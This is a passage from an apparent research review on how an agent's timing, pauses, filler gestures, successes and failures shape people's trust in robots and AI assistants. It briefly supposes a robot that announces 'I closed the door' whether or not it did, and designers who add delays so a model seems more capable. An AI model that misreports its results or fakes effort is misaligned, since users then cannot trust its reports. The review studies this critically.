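Much of the other research on smart glasses addresses different questions. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of the field, includes a study of why Americans accept AI-powered eyewear. Acceptance was associated with how intelligent, natural, useful and attractive people found the glasses, and with their privacy concerns. According to the survey, such measures describe the value people see in a product and whether they expect to use it, so high scores don't show that someone can tell, for example, whether the garage door is closed.

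The 2018 privacy result is the one most worth testing again with glasses. VisionClaw sends sound and about one camera image per second to the language model, unless the wearer switches to an audio-only mode. The agent is only a voice, so it can't mislead the wearer by appearing to leave. But if a later version adds a character that walks away when the wearer asks for privacy, the wearer may feel reassured even though the camera is still on their face.

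## Speed, pauses and delayed completion

Users can treat the time a character takes to walk to a door and back as a cue, but they can interpret it in opposite ways. A slow robot may look careful or clumsy, and an instant answer may look expert or careless. The right interpretation depends on what sets the pace, which could be the task, the agent's skill, an internet connection or a designer's decision to add a delay.

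Users can notice four separate times:

| What the user notices | What they may infer | When the inference is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Silence before a reply | Thought, a fault, or being ignored | The silence grows with the difficulty of the question and not with network traffic |
| A pause during an action | Doubt or care | The agent stops only when it needs more information |
| The total time | Skill, effort or a hard task | The user compares the same job done with the same safeguards, and knows how often it fails |
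| An absence while the agent works out of sight | That it is doing the job, or has got stuck | The agent comes back only once it has finished, and the user knows how long the job usually takes |

### The length of the whole job

Cha and colleagues also tested speed in their 2015 paper, which found that talking robots seemed better at physical tasks. Online participants watched two videos of the robot fetching the ready meal, a task that took it 2.3 minutes in one and 1.15 minutes in the other. After each, they rated the robot on the same list of 14 household chores.

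The slow robot averaged 3.66 out of 7 and the fast one 4.00. Participants noticed the difference in speed, but some said the fast robot was "still not fast enough", and others said its speed had no bearing on other tasks. When participants picked the more capable robot for each chore, they chose the fast one 51.8% of the time and the slow one 30.4%.

The paper is inconsistent about how many people these figures come from. Cha and colleagues recruited 20 people, all of whom passed the checks, but they also mention 14 participants and report a test that implies 26. The percentages suggest that 20 is right. If 20 people each made a choice for 14 chores, there were 280 choices, and 30.4% and 51.8% correspond to 85 and 145 of them. Neither 14 nor 26 people could produce both percentages if each answered for every chore.

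The statistics also leave it unclear whether the small rise was real. The researchers wanted to show that the slow robot scored no more than 0.3 points below the fast one. They report a difference of 0.296, just inside that limit, but the averages they give differ by 0.34, which is outside it. Their test result (t = −1.796, p = .042) better fits a test of whether the fast robot scored higher at all, and it is weak evidence that it did. Even so, the effect is small. In the speech experiment, fetching the meal instead of dropping it raised the same ratings by 1.27 points, almost four times as much.

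Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa had run a pilot in 2013, *Effects of Robot Capability on User Acceptance*, in which they showed 16 people videos of their robot HERB microwaving a meal. The slow version took almost 5 minutes and included extra movements that the real robot used to work out where its hand was. The fast version left these out and took less than a minute. Participants rated how much they would want the robot to do various jobs on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 2.98 for the slow robot and 3.21 for the fast one. These ratings measure willingness to use the robot, which can differ from perceived ability, as with one participant who would simply rather do their own laundry.

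Several participants praised the fast robot, and one said it "seemed to know what to do without a lot of pausing". But another found it "less deliberate and methodical", and a third worried that a faster robot might spill coffee. These doubts were reasonable, because HERB's extra movements had a purpose, and a robot that skipped them without better sensing would probably miss more often.

A short time is therefore good evidence of skill only if the robot still does the job properly. A robot that takes 1.15 minutes but drops every second meal delivers one meal every 2.3 minutes on average. That is no faster than the slow robot if the slow one never drops any, and someone also has to clean up the dropped meals.

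### Pauses during a movement

Two robots can take the same time to do a job even if one moves steadily and the other keeps stopping. Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied this difference in *Expressive Robot Motion Timing*, using a robot arm that carried a cup from a table and held it out for someone to take. The arm always followed the same path, and only the timing changed.

The researchers first asked 61 people online to describe the robot in their own words after seeing 8 of 20 timings. The most common kind of description concerned care and doubt, with words such as "careful", "deliberate" and "hesitant". The researchers found it hard to tell which of these words implied skill and which implied a lack of it.

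They then had 40 people rate four versions of the movement from 1 to 7. The arm was fast or slow overall, and it either paused or did not. At each speed, the versions with and without a pause took the same total time, so the comparison isolates the effect of pausing. Pausing made the robot seem less competent and less confident (p < .0001 for both), where "confident" means how sure of itself the robot seemed. Higher speed made the robot seem more confident (p = .0013) but not reliably more competent, which agrees with the small effect of speed on Cha and colleagues' ratings. The published tests imply slightly more ratings than 40 people could have given, but the effects of pausing are so large that this probably doesn't matter.

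Participants also thought the cup was lighter when the arm moved fast, although this arm didn't need to move differently with a heavier load. Pauses didn't affect how heavy they thought it was.

In a second experiment, another 40 people rated movements that sped up or slowed down partway. The more often the robot changed speed, the lower they rated its competence and confidence. Movements that slowed towards the end rated best, and participants often commented that the robot was slowing to hand the object over smoothly. People seem to accept slowness when they can see a reason for it in the task.

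Some participants said that a pausing robot looked as if it was planning or trying to locate something. Zhou and colleagues built a mathematical model on this idea. The observer in the model assumes that the robot starts with some certainty about its task, learns more as it goes, and prefers timings with a low cost:

cost = k × total time + 1 ÷ final certainty

The number k sets how much weight the robot gives to speed. Its final certainty is its starting certainty plus whatever it learns on the way, and it learns most per second when it stands still. Suppose a pause adds 0.5 to its certainty. For a robot that starts at 1, the second part of the cost falls from 1 to 0.67. For one that starts at 0.5, it falls from 2 to 1, a drop three times as large. An uncertain robot gains more from pausing, so by Bayes' theorem an observer who sees a pause should think it more likely that the robot is uncertain.

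The model's predictions correlated at 0.86 with people's average ratings of eight timings, compared with about 0.3 when the researchers fitted it to random numbers. However, they tuned three of the model's settings to those same ratings and left tests on new movements for future work.

The observer's reasoning would be sound if a robot stopped only to look. Zhou and colleagues scripted their arm's pauses, so the pauses were unrelated to its ability. Real robots also stop to compute the next movement, or because a person is in the way or the connection has dropped. A designer could make pauses more informative by having the robot turn its camera towards the object it is unsure about. The user would then have reason to doubt the robot's grip on that object, but not its skill in general.

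A robot's pause can also change what people do without giving them any information about its abilities. Admoni, Dragan and colleagues (2014), in *Deliberate Delays During Robot-to-Human Handovers Improve Compliance With Gaze Communication*, studied a robot that used its gaze to communicate while handing over an object. When the robot held on to the object until it had finished looking, people's attention returned to its head, and they noticed the gaze more and followed it more often, even when this meant doing something counterintuitive. The delay made the robot's suggestion easier to notice but no more likely to be right, so anyone who followed a mistaken suggestion because of the delay would be relying on the robot too much.

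### Silence before an answer

In spoken English, the gap between speakers averages about a quarter of a second, according to earlier research reviewed in *Wait for It* (Arora, Lodha and Siddharth, 2026). Listeners tend to hear longer gaps as hesitation, confusion or a loss of interest. Agents that use language models often take longer than a quarter of a second to reply. The robot in *Fast Multi-Party Open-Ended Conversation with a Social Robot* (2025) took 1.35 seconds on average and up to 4.88 seconds. The delays made the conversation seem less natural, and people and the robot often talked over each other. More than half of the average delay came from the online service that generated the replies, so silence that a listener might take for thought was partly the response time of a remote server.

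People once seemed to hold slowness against a machine. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, ran seven studies with 1,928 people in all. None of the studies involved a robot, and participants read how long each prediction had taken instead of waiting for it. In one study, 486 people judged sales forecasts that supposedly came from either a colleague or an algorithm:

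| Average rating of accuracy (1 to 7) | Quick forecast | Slow forecast |
|---|---|---|
| From a colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| From an algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |

Participants took slowness as a sign of effort in both the colleague and the algorithm, but gave only the colleague credit for it. About four in five thought forecasting was difficult for a person, and about as many thought it was easy for an algorithm. Efendić and colleagues suggest that people give a machine no credit for effort on a task they think is easy for it.

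The preference for speed also affected decisions with money at stake. In the last study, 200 people each picked three football predictions and earned a small bonus for every correct one. The researchers randomly assigned each prediction a response time of about 1 to 3 seconds or about 11 to 13 seconds, so the times gave no information about which predictions were better. People still picked quick predictions 63.5% of the time.

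When the researchers described a forecast as very difficult, people judged slow predictions to be more accurate than quick ones. This may help explain why Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) reached the opposite conclusion about algorithms in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, which focused on weighty decisions such as parole. If people judge slowness by how hard they think a job is for a machine, they might think better of a slow robot when it folds laundry but worse of it when it tells the time. Neither team tested this with a robot.

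People seem more willing to credit a language model with thinking. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people do writing or advice tasks with a text assistant that began answering after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Participants rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 out of 7 after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 and 6.11 after 20. Their trust in the information didn't differ reliably across the three delays. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 45% said it made little or no difference to them, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, and 14% suspected a technical problem.

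The extra delay came from the researchers' server, which held back text that the model had already begun to produce, so the delay was not evidence of thought. Tan warned in an interview with Washington Square News (2026) that a designer who wanted a model to seem more powerful than it is "could just make it slow".

A longer silence sometimes does reflect more work. Reasoning models, which do extra computation before they answer, may take longer over harder questions. But their speed also depends on how busy the provider is. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined delays caused by congestion on a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. In 324,029 conversations, these delays gave answers no detectable advantage in the votes, but visitors became less likely to ask another question, by 1.3 percentage points each time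 the wait doubled. A delay can therefore make people use an agent less without changing how they rate it.

### Gestures that cover a delay

An embodied character can make a gesture, such as scratching its chin, while its software prepares a reply. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this helps. In virtual reality, 54 people talked freely to nine characters, which began to answer after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. During the wait, the characters stood still, showed a loading icon with a sound, or made a thinking gesture and said something like "Hmm, let's see". Each participant experienced all nine combinations.

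The length of the delay mattered much more than what filled it. Of the 54 participants, 31 chose a character that replied after 1.5 seconds as their favourite, and 33 chose one that took 6.5 seconds as their least favourite. Random choice would give about 18 in each case. With no filler, people also agreed less that the character was "reliable, competent, and interactive" at 6.5 seconds than at 1.5. This statement combines three qualities, so the slow character may have been rated lower only because it seemed less interactive.

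Delay lowered competence ratings. Thinking gestures and phrases made the 4-second and 6.5-second replies seem quicker, but they didn't reliably raise those ratings at any given delay. The loading icon had no reliable benefit.

Arora and colleagues tested gestures and speech separately. Eighteen people chatted in virtual reality with a character that ran on Google's Gemini model and took about two seconds to reply. During the wait, the character did nothing, showed a spinner above its head, said "Hmm" or something similar, or gestured by tapping its fingers or by folding its arms and looking around. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the gesturing character 4.22 for liveliness, compared with 3.44 for the one that said "Hmm" and 3.39 for the one with the spinner. The character that did nothing scored 3.67, and the difference between it and the gesturing character could be due to chance,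 though the researchers advise designers to use gestures. Ratings of intelligence didn't differ reliably between versions.

One participant was happy to wait while the character seemed to be thinking, and said that it "felt polite to wait". This is good for the conversation, but it could also lead people to misjudge what the system is doing. If the connection had failed while the software kept playing the thinking gesture, the participant would have been waiting for a reply that wasn't coming. A spinner can mislead in the same way, but it at least reminds people that they are dealing with software.

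A progress bar can give users real information if the system knows how long the wait will be. *Behavioral and Symbolic Fillers as Delay Mitigation for Embodied Conversational Agents* (Gonzales, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 24 people interviewed four virtual job applicants, who gave scripted answers after 2, 4 or 8 seconds. One applicant wore a badge that filled with green light as the answer approached, and another had a progress bar in a thought bubble. The third made thinking movements and occasionally said "Hhm", and the fourth made only idle movements.

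Unlike the thinking movements, the bars showed exactly when the answer would come. Yet 67% of participants preferred the movements, which felt natural, and only about 17% preferred either bar. People also found the response time more appropriate with the movements, and they looked away from the applicant's face more often when there was a bar. A system with a real language model would have to estimate the wait, and a bar based on a bad estimate would lose its advantage.

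### Waiting for a task done out of sight

An agent that has gone to close a door is silent for much longer than one composing a sentence, and the user can't see whether it is working. Kim and colleagues' 2018 experiment used the same waiting times for all three versions of their assistant, so the walking woman's higher ratings show the effect of what people saw during and around a wait. The experiment doesn't show whether a longer or shorter absence would have made people more confident. Neither does Randhavane and colleagues' 2019 experiment, because their virtual man stayed away for five seconds whatever the task.

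Experiments on other kinds of waiting have varied the length of the wait separately from what people see or hear during it. Maslych and colleagues did this for spoken replies. Chen and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Buell and Norton that did it with simulated travel and dating websites. Some users watched a display of the site searching while they waited, and others got identical results without seeing any work. Users valued the service more with the display at every wait from 10 to 60 seconds, and they tended to value it less as the wait grew. The number of sites actually searched made no difference to them.

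Chen and colleagues found something similar when the website sometimes replayed a stored answer all at once instead of letting visitors watch it appear. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. Voters also called the replayed version less complete and more often incorrect.

If these results carry over to errands, watching an agent set off should raise people's confidence more than a long absence does. Nobody appears to have tested this with an embodied agent that works out of sight. An experiment could vary how long the agent is away and whether participants see a character walk out, see it stand still, or only hear a voice. For half of the participants, the agent would return only after finishing the job. Otherwise the experiment would measure only how people respond to a wait unrelated to the agent's progress.

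When a robot's return depends on whether it finished the job, the length of the wait can be very good evidence of success or failure. Suppose a household robot closes the door on 9 trips out of 10 and comes straight back, within 30 seconds on half of those trips and within 60 seconds on 95% of them. On the tenth trip it gets stuck and doesn't return. The user should start out 90% sure of success. If the robot isn't back after 30 seconds, the user should be 82% sure, and after a minute only 31%. A user who still thinks after a minute that the robot is just being thorough is overtrusting it.

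This calculation requires knowing how long the job normally takes, which a new owner won't know. The robot could help by giving an estimate before it leaves. Returning too early is also informative. If a robot sent to a door 10 metres away returns after 5 seconds, it can't have reached the door, because it would have had to average 4 metres a second.

A virtual character's return would give the same information only if the software kept the character out of the room until a sensor detected that the door was shut.

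## How success and failure change confidence and reliance

Someone who walks to the door and finds that the agent has shut it has direct feedback on one attempt, and no longer has to judge the agent by its walk or by how long it was away. How much that should change their expectations depends on how much evidence their first impression was based on.

### What one outcome is worth

Statisticians often describe a belief about an unknown success rate with a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), where a and b work like counts of the successes and failures the user has already seen. The user's estimate of the success rate is a ÷ (a + b). Each new success adds 1 to a, and each new failure adds 1 to b.

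Suppose two people expect a household robot to close the door on 80% of attempts. The first has often watched a neighbour use the same model and holds a fairly firm belief, Beta(8, 2), with the weight of ten observed attempts. The second has only seen an advertisement and holds a less firm belief, Beta(1.6, 0.4), with the weight of two. Both then watch the robot succeed twice and fail three times.

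| | Firm belief | Loose belief |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 ÷ 10 = 80% | 1.6 ÷ 2 = 80% |
| After 2 successes and 3 failures | 10 ÷ 15 = 67% | 3.6 ÷ 7 = 51% |
| After 20 successes and 30 failures | 28 ÷ 60 = 47% | 21.6 ÷ 52 = 42% |

Both people reason sensibly. If the robot's true success rate is 40%, the second person gets close to it sooner. But a robot that succeeds 80% of the time will fail at least three times in about one of every 17 runs of five attempts, and then the first person's estimate will be better.

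With no direct feedback, both people stay at 80% for as long as they own the robot. They do worse if they mistake the robot's reports for outcomes. Suppose it announces "I closed the door" after each of five trips, whether or not it did. Someone who counts these reports as five successes moves from 80% to 87% with the firm belief and to 94% with the loose one. The person with the loose belief is easier to mislead because they adjust more to each apparent success, which would also help them learn faster from real outcomes.

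The tally assumes that the robot's ability stays constant and that every attempt tests the same ability. The first assumption is false when a motor wears down, and the second is false when a robot shuts doors perfectly but mishears requests. In that case, its failures should lower confidence in its hearing, not in its arm.

### How ratings move after success and failure

Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, measured trust on a scale from 0 to 100 after every event instead of once at the end. Thirty students at Virginia Tech worked with a four-legged robot that had an arm and a small screen. In one task it fetched foam bricks for a wall, and in the other it counted the bricks left in storage. In both tasks the robot succeeded and looked glad, then failed, then showed a sad face and apologized.

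| Average trust | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task | 65.3 | 65.2 |
| After the success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After the failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |

Trust fell almost twice as far after a failure as it rose after a success. A careful observer would react in much the same way, because a score of 65 can rise by only 35 points, while a score of 76 can fall by 76. If we treat the scores as estimates of a success rate, the rise from 65.3 to 76.5 fits a person who gave their initial belief about as much weight as two observed attempts. That person's score should fall to 58 after a failure, and the students' score fell to 57. For counting, the same calculation gives 59, but the actual score was 54, so the students reacted to failure more strongly than the calculation predicts. This check is rough because the questionnaire covered friendliness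 and communication as well as reliability.

The apology restored 44% of the trust lost in the first task, although the robot had made no new attempt. Most of the recovery came from questions about how pleasant and communicative the robot was, and less from those about its competence. Naderi and colleagues also compared the five students with the most favourable attitudes to robots and the five with the least. Trust in the more favourable group fell only modestly after a failure, as would be expected if their beliefs were firm, but five people are too few to establish a pattern.

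*Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013) tracked people's trust while they shared control with a robot whose reliability dropped during the run. An early drop in reliability reduced trust at the time, but ratings taken after the run did not show the loss. Trust also showed inertia, meaning it was slow to follow changes in reliability. When the robot displayed its confidence, people changed how they divided control with it, independently of how much they trusted it.

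Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) found in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* that drops in reliability changed how often and when people switched the robot between manual and automatic modes. People's trust followed their own actions more closely than the robot's performance. A summary of the project on Grantome, a database of research grants, reports that operators trusted the robot more when they were less aware of its situation. This suggests their trust was poorly calibrated, because being less aware of what a robot is doing doesn't make the robot more reliable.

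Research since 2025 has looked more closely at different kinds of failure. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 326 people online $10 each and had them bet $2 at a time on either a robot arm putting a plastic water bottle in the bin or a coin toss. People rated their confidence in each bet from 1 to 5, and the researchers made the rating negative if the person chose the coin. After a first bet, each person watched one of 11 videos and bet again.

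| What the robot did in the video | Change in score if the video ended there | Change if the robot then succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle instead of gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze for 15 seconds | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Succeeded straight away | | +1.31 |

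Of the five failures, clumsiness and freezing lowered people's confidence most, and handling the wrong object lowered it least. However, the evidence that the failures differed in their effect is only suggestive after correction for multiple tests (p = .068, against a threshold of .05). Confidence clearly differed between videos with and without a success. A failure that the robot fixed within the same video had no detectable effect on confidence.

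Everyone then watched two plain successes. By the end, 95% of participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3, although people whose first video showed only a failure still scored lower than the rest (3.88 against 4.58). Forgiving the robot this quickly can be reasonable. One failure and two successes should move any estimate of its success rate towards two-thirds, so anyone who started below that should end with a higher estimate. And a person who thinks the robot succeeds 67% of the time can be very sure that it is a better bet than a coin flip.

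Repeated failures seem to lower people's trust in a robot less when they are all of the same kind. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* by Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), 54 people each solved six puzzles with a robot that placed four of the seven pieces. The robot failed in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles by freezing, putting a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or moving away without gripping the piece. Some people saw the same failure three times, and others saw each kind once. Trust and perceived intelligence fell further when the failures varied.

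Separate tallies for each function help to explain this. Suppose a job requires the robot to plan, grip and keep moving, and the user starts at Beta(8, 2) for each, an expected success rate of 80%. Three failures to grip lower the grip estimate to 62%, so the chance of completing the job is 62% × 80% × 80%, or 39%. One failure of each kind lowers all three estimates to 73%, which gives almost the same chance, 38%. But a user who knows that the grip is at fault can put the piece into the robot's hand and expect success 64% of the time. Doing the same after one failure of each kind raises the chance only to 53%.

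Tabatabaei and colleagues also varied whether the robot acknowledged its failures. The robot scored higher when it acknowledged them, even if it said only that something might have gone wrong. The researchers scripted these remarks, so the remarks were not evidence that the robot could detect a failure by itself.

### Following a robot that has just failed

People's ratings of a robot don't always match how they behave towards it. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015), a home companion robot either worked properly or malfunctioned, and then made unusual requests of people. They rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but its faults made little difference to whether they did what it asked. The kind of request did matter, for instance whether they could undo its effects.

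In *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* (Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022), one of the robot's requests was to pour orange juice on a plant, and 27 of the 40 participants did so. None of the 27 said they obeyed because of the robot's authority. A person could pour the juice without believing the robot had a good reason to ask, since the experimenters arranged the visit and would presumably take responsibility for the plant. Washburn and colleagues also describe an experiment in which students let a robot carrying a box of cookies follow them into a dormitory, and many of them recognized afterwards that this was a security risk. In both cases people relied on the robot, or at least complied, without being confident in it.

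Reliance can stay the same even when confidence changes, because it is usually a yes-or-no choice. Suppose someone will follow a robot's directions as long as they think the robot is more likely to be right than they are, and they give their own guess a 60% chance of being right. If a mistake lowers their confidence in the robot from 90% to 65%, they have lost a lot of trust in it but will still follow it.

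This may partly explain the result of the best-known experiment on overtrust in robots. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had 26 people follow a robot to a meeting room. The robot guided half of them badly, entering the wrong room and circling twice, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). While the participants sat in the meeting room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", then lit up and pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway participants had come in by. All 26 followed it.

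The surprising part of this result rests on 13 people, who all followed the robot after watching it make mistakes. If only 80% of people would follow a robot after that, all 13 would still do so in about one experiment in 18. Further sessions, which brought the total to 42 volunteers, gave people stronger reasons to doubt the robot. An experimenter told several participants that it had broken down. Others saw it point to a dark room with no visible way out. Only some of these went where it pointed, but most still didn't leave the way they had come in.

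The researchers suggested that people under time pressure may have treated the robot as an authority figure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered. Participants may have guessed that they were in no real danger, followed out of politeness, or thought they had to follow to finish the experiment. It is also unclear whether following the robot was a mistake. Smoke filled the corridor people had entered through, so a sensible person might have preferred a different exit regardless of who pointed to it.

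Mistakes did reduce trust when the stakes were lower. Robinette found that trust fell significantly after a single failure in a navigation task. Georgia Tech Research Institute likewise reports that participants in simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes before.

Washburn and colleagues tried to challenge the earlier findings with a robot in a university library. Students followed it to three stops and left a package at each. On one route, the last stop was a door with a sign warning that opening it would sound an alarm. Nobody opened it, even when the robot waited for a minute. When the robot nudged the door, all three people who saw this took it for a malfunction, and one ran back to the start to report it. The researchers conclude that an obvious enough failure does deter people. But the robot communicated by beeps, and participants said they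 weren't sure what it wanted at the door, so leaving the door closed doesn't show that they were refusing a request.

Their other proposal, that following a robot narrows people's attention, is more useful for interpreting the fire experiment. On a second route, the robot stopped next to an emergency exit. Participants noticed the exit in 6 of 14 trials when the robot beeped and in none of 6 when it spoke. The difference could be chance, but the researchers also report that only about a third of the participants in the 2016 experiment noticed the doorway they had come in by. People who overlooked the doorway weren't choosing the robot over it, so following the robot is weak evidence of their confidence in it.

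Later experiments confirm that people follow evacuation robots. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm near 112 unsuspecting people while a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. They report that 95.28% followed the robot. That percentage matches 101 out of 106 people, so it seems to exclude a few participants. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* describes a preregistered virtual-reality repeat of a physical evacuation study. People's choice of exit, evacuation time and trust in the robot closely matched those in the real building.

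These two studies mainly compared individuals with groups, one robot with several, and real buildings with virtual ones. They support the finding that people follow a guide robot in an alarm, but add little to the finding that people follow one that has just led them astray. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), from the same line of research, acknowledges that the original work left many factors unexplored.

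### A robot crane at four levels of reliability

In *Validating Trust in Human-Robot Interaction Through Virtual Reality*, Rodriguez, Deep and colleagues (2023) tested each person's reliance on a robot 96 times, whereas an evacuation tests it once. The 119 participants worked as quality inspectors in a simulated warehouse, some at a computer screen and others in a virtual-reality headset. A robotic crane brought each package, and a scanner gave a poor view of the contents. After the participant made a first decision, the crane sounded an alarm if it classified the contents as wrong, and the participant could change their mind. The crane was right 100%, 91%, 75% or 50% of the time, in separate blocks of 24 packages. Halfway through each block, participants saw a report on their accuracy and speed.

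The researchers counted how often people sent a package when the crane stayed silent ("reliance") and how often they rejected one when the crane sounded the alarm ("compliance"). In the 91% block, reliance rose after the report and compliance fell. In the 50% block the reverse happened, and in the other two blocks neither changed. The pattern was the same on the screen and in the headset. The researchers infer that people found 91% reliability good enough to tolerate some errors.

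How often people obeyed the crane's silence and how often they obeyed its alarms changed in opposite directions, although a person who learns to depend more on a good robot should do both more often. People seem to have become readier to send everything in the 91% block and readier to reject everything in the 50% block. The bonus scheme makes the second change look like a mistake, because a worker who decided at once could expect to earn more by sending any package with better than a 37.5% chance of being correct. If about half the packages were correct, a fast worker should have ignored a crane that was right only half the time and sent every package, but people obeyed its alarms more. The experiment tested only four levels of reliability and found no change at 100%, so it can't locate a threshold near 91%.

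Being in the headset seemed to make people defer more, particularly after the report. The researchers counted a decision as deferral if the participant scanned and processed the package in under two seconds, which left little time to think. The difference was not significant (p = .07), although they call it significant in their conclusion, and the published test implies that the comparison included only about 27 people. They also suggest that a body could improve calibration, but they say that people deferred more to the embodied crane regardless of its reliability, which would be poor resolution.

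### Performance against appearance

Pooling many experiments gives a better idea of how much a robot's performance matters compared with its looks. Hancock and colleagues did this in 2011 and 2021. *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation*, which summarizes both analyses, reports that in the first, factors such as reliability and failure rate influenced trust in a robot most, while users' characteristics had no significant association with it. The second also found that the robot mattered more than the user, but that some human factors, such as satisfaction with the interaction, had an effect.

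*Human–Robot Interaction in Indoor Mobile Robotics*, a 2026 review, ranks robot-related factors as a group above the task and the user, but that group includes appearance and personality as well as reliability and capability, so the ranking doesn't compare performance with appearance. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* describes the 2011 result as an association, which doesn't show that better performance raises trust.

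In most single experiments, performance mattered more when people could see it. In the kitchen videos by Cha's team, success raised ratings of physical ability about three times as much as speech did, though in the Nao experiment fluent speech softened the effect of wrong answers. Changing appearance alone can have no detectable effect. In *Behavioral and Perceptual Responses to 3D Character and Volumetric Avatars*, de Souza Cardoso, Schwandt and colleagues (2026) had people rewire a beeping box while two virtual advisers gave conflicting instructions. The same actor played both advisers, one shown as an animated character and the other as a three-dimensional video recording. People switched between them, and the researchers detected no difference in trust. Both sets of instructions led to success, so the outcomes gave participants no reason to prefer either adviser.

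### When a visible success misleads

A user can see the result and still misjudge it. In Violette and colleagues' experiment, a robot arm was supposed to throw away a plastic bottle. Among the people who watched it throw away a thermos and leave the bottle on the table, 42% called the attempt a success. The arm had moved smoothly and put something bottle-shaped in the bin. Others noticed the mistake but gave the robot credit for its skill. One person who saw it throw away the stapler wrote, "I know it is capable but not sure overall." That specific judgement is probably sound, because picking up a stapler is fair evidence that the robot can grip objects but poor evidence that it can recognize them.

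The experiment also deceived participants by not telling them that a person was steering the arm by remote control in every video. They could not have detected this from the outcomes. The successes and failures therefore showed only what the arm could do under human control.

Hidden operators can raise confidence far beyond what the evidence supports. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a robot's software can clear a table. Capable software succeeds 90% of the time and incapable software 10%. A viewer who assumes the robot is autonomous should be 90% sure the software is capable after one success and 99.9% sure after three. But if half of all such demonstrations have a hidden operator, who succeeds 90% of the time whatever the software can do, the viewer should be only 64% sure after one success and 67% sure after three. Further successes in the same demonstration add almost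 no evidence because the operator would probably have produced them too, so the viewer needs to know who is in control.

People are not good at telling whether a robot is autonomous or remote-controlled. An operator drove Washburn and colleagues' library robot by remote control throughout. Afterwards, participants who had heard only beeps agreed that it was autonomous (4.00 out of 5) but also leaned towards thinking it was remote-controlled (3.41). Those who had heard it speak were less inclined to think it was remote-controlled (2.25). Only 25 people answered, and the difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance. A hidden researcher also controlled the 2016 evacuation robot, so participants who seemed to trust a machine were unknowingly obeying a person.

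A remotely operated success is still good evidence about the robot's hardware. If an operator can make a robotic hand fold a shirt, its fingers and motors are good enough for that task, and only the software remains in doubt. Conversely, someone who suspects an operator behind every smooth performance will learn too little from a robot that is working alone.

### Doubt that nobody tests

Undertrust tends to last because people seldom give work to a machine they doubt. A single early failure can cause undertrust, even when the machine is good.

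Users with a loose belief learn faster than users with a firm one only while they keep using the robot. Suppose that users delegate a job only if they expect at least a 60% chance of success, and that the robot succeeds 90% of the time. If its first attempt fails, the expectation of a user with the firm belief drops from 80% to 73%, so they keep delegating and soon see successes. The expectation of a user with the loose belief drops from 80% to 53%, so they stop. One in ten users with the loose belief will see the first attempt fail and give up on a good robot, and nothing afterwards will correct them. A user who starts undecided, at 50%, never tries it.

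*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) gives some evidence that people who take over from a robot tend not to regain trust in it. The model treats a person's trust in a medicine-delivery robot as either high or low, and estimates the chance that it changes after each event. When people with low trust took manual control of the delivery, their trust stayed low with a probability of 1. An estimate of exactly 1 probably means that nobody in the data regained trust this way, not that nobody ever could. An apology and a promise after a failure turned low trust into high trust only 4% of the time. Successful deliveries by the robot did repair trust, but people who take manual control don't see the robot succeed.

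The US military may have had the same problem with SWORDS, a remotely operated combat robot. Washburn and colleagues recount that the robots moved unexpectedly during acceptance tests because of a loose wire, a broken solder joint and an overheated motor. Engineers strengthened the design before it passed safety certification. Three robots went to Iraq in 2007, but they had a reputation for being faulty, and soldiers refused to take them on patrol, where the soldiers could have learned whether the repairs had worked. The soldiers may still have been right, because one unexpected movement by an armed robot can kill someone. It makes sense to demand far more than a 60% chance of success before trying one.

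## Measuring confidence with ratings after each task

The soldiers who refused to take SWORDS robots on patrol showed that they would not rely on them there, but not how likely they thought another malfunction was. To learn that, researchers have to ask, and the wording and timing of the question largely determine whether they can compare the answer with what the robot does.

### One question for each ability

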